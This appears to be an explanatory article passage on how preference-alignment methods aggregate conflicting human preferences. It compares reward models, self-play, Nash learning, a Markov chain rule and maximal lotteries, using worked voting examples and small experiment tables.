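*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* cites 2026 papers that change the game by using more than two players or by having one player move first. It also proves that the convergence rate of one Nash learning algorithm depends on how far preferences depart from a single score, so the algorithm needs fewer steps when preferences are nearly transitive.

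### Adding a third colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the standard method with self-play on a small artificial problem in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all the pairwise votes, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda score. Without green, blue wins by both pairwise majority and Borda score.

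The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from each set of preferences and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to name a favourite colour.

| Preferences | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Self-play (SPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Green added | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Even cycle of three colours | Always green | About a third each |

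Adding green reversed the standard method's choice between red and blue, although nobody had changed their mind about those two. In the cycle, the three colours tied, and the standard method picked one only because of tiny errors in the fitted scores.

These results confirm the theory in a setting with few of the difficulties of real training. The self-play model got its win rates directly from the table of votes, so no preference model had to learn them. The researchers also filled a tenth of each training batch with an even mix of the three colours, and set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero for both methods.

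It is also debatable whether red is the wrong answer. Two of the five people rank blue last, but nobody ranks red last. If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, red scores 7 and blue 6. A developer's choice between them depends on whether satisfying a majority matters more than avoiding answers that many people dislike.

### Keeping scores but changing the weights

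A developer can sometimes follow majorities and still use scores. In the colour example, counting each comparison of red with blue more than twice puts blue above red in a Bradley–Terry fit, and all three scores then follow the majority order. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, and assume that each principle corresponds to a direction in the space a model uses to represent responses. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, they show that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce two conditions. A response that every voter prefers to another must get the higher score, and the scores must follow the majorities whenever some available reward function can do so.

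*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) reports that a small change to the training objective can guarantee agreement with majorities. It also argues that the standard method often agrees with them already. This argument relies on a single person labelling each comparison. If those labels are transitive, the response that wins the most comparisons also beats all the others. But one person's label may not match the preference of most of the population.

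Weights can also correct for duplicate responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the usual fitting method is sensitive to near-duplicates and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others. In the even cycle with two copies of A, counting each copy as half a response restores the tie.

No weighting can make scores follow all three majorities in a cycle. It can only determine which of them the scores contradict.

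### A chain of improvements

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, by Koriyama and Liang, criticises Nash learning for being pessimistic, because it prepares for the strongest possible opponent. A person using an assistant is not trying to find the one response that would beat the assistant's answer. Koriyama and Liang instead imagine repeatedly replacing a response with one that people tend to prefer. From the current response x, the next response is y with a probability proportional to

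μ(y) × e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) can be the log-odds of preferring y to x. After many replacements, the share of the time spent on each response settles down, and these shares are the probabilities the language model should learn.

The table compares the rules on the cycle with majorities of 80%, 60% and 60%. The last three rows use log-odds, a penalty of strength 1 and a reference model that gives each response equal probability.

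| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Reward equal to average log-odds | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Nash learning | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| Markov chain | 39% | 25% | 36% |

Although the two rules without a penalty disagree completely, the three with one barely differ. Koriyama and Liang prove a general version of this near-agreement. When preferences are close to fitting a single score, the chain and a natural algorithm for Nash learning both approximately reproduce reward-based training on average preferences in their first step. From the second step on, they make approximately the same correction for cycles. A developer who keeps a strong penalty therefore gains little by choosing carefully between the chain and Nash learning.

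A strong cycle can make the chain favor other responses over a majority winner. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with 90% majorities, and D beats each of them 55% of the time. With the same penalty and a uniform reference model, Nash learning gives D 29% of the time, more than any other response, while the chain gives it 13% of the time, less than any other. From A, the chain nearly always moves to C, which beats A by much more than D does. A cycle with such large majorities could arise only if many people had cyclic preferences themselves, so this weakness should rarely matter for pooled annotations.

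### Which rule suits which cycle

If mistakes caused the cycle, there is a best response, and randomising only makes the language model give it less often. In a cycle of three responses with equal margins, a maximal lottery would give the worst one a third of the time. It is better to repeat the comparisons and fit scores to the larger dataset.

A lottery can also magnify small errors. Munos and colleagues argue that their solution is less sensitive than a reward model to the mix of people in the population. In their example, a small change in that mix slightly changes the probabilities in a nearly even lottery but makes the reward model switch from one response to another. But a lottery's probabilities can also change abruptly. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 50.1% prefer C to A. The lottery gives C about 75% of the time. If C's support against A falls to 49.9%,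 A becomes the majority winner and C's probability drops to zero. The penalty for moving away from the reference model makes such changes more gradual.

Randomising makes most sense when a population is divided. If three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, any fixed choice gives one group its last choice every time. An even lottery gives everyone their first, second and last choices equally often. But a developer who can tell which group a user belongs to could always give that user their first choice. When a divided population has no cycle, other rules represent minorities better. For example, if 60% of people favour A and 40% favour B, giving the favourite response of a randomly chosen person would produce A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that aims for such proportions and lets the developer trade them off against choosing the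 majority winner.

Majority winners and maximal lotteries depend on how many people prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of people find a joke slightly funny and 40% find it deeply offensive, both rules include the joke. Borda scores seem to reflect some of the strength of people's preferences, as they did for red and blue, but only through the number of options people rank in between, which depends on the other options on the list. Pairwise comparisons cannot determine a population's average reward, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two Bradley–Terry groups. Where strength matters, as it does for harmful content, developers need ratings or explicit rules as well as comparisons.

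The case for a lottery is weaker when the cycle is in one person's preferences. Before the draw, someone with Fishburn's kind of preferences would prefer nothing to a maximal lottery, but in an even cycle they would be just as happy with any one of the three responses as with the lottery. After the draw, they would prefer another response to the one they got. If the cycle comes from regret, the developer could let the person choose from all three responses at once, since a cycle in pairwise choices need not prevent someone from settling on one. If it comes from conflicting criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, finding out which criterion matters for the task is more useful than a lottery. For example, a student who needs a correct proof should not get a clear but wrong one a third of the time.

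None of these rules can correct for menu dependence, because they all start from a table of pairwise preferences. In the earlier example of regret with three options, C lost both pairwise comparisons but was the clear favourite when people saw all three. Borda scoring ranks C last, and a maximal lottery never selects it. If a product shows users three drafts side by side, the developer needs to collect choices from sets of three.
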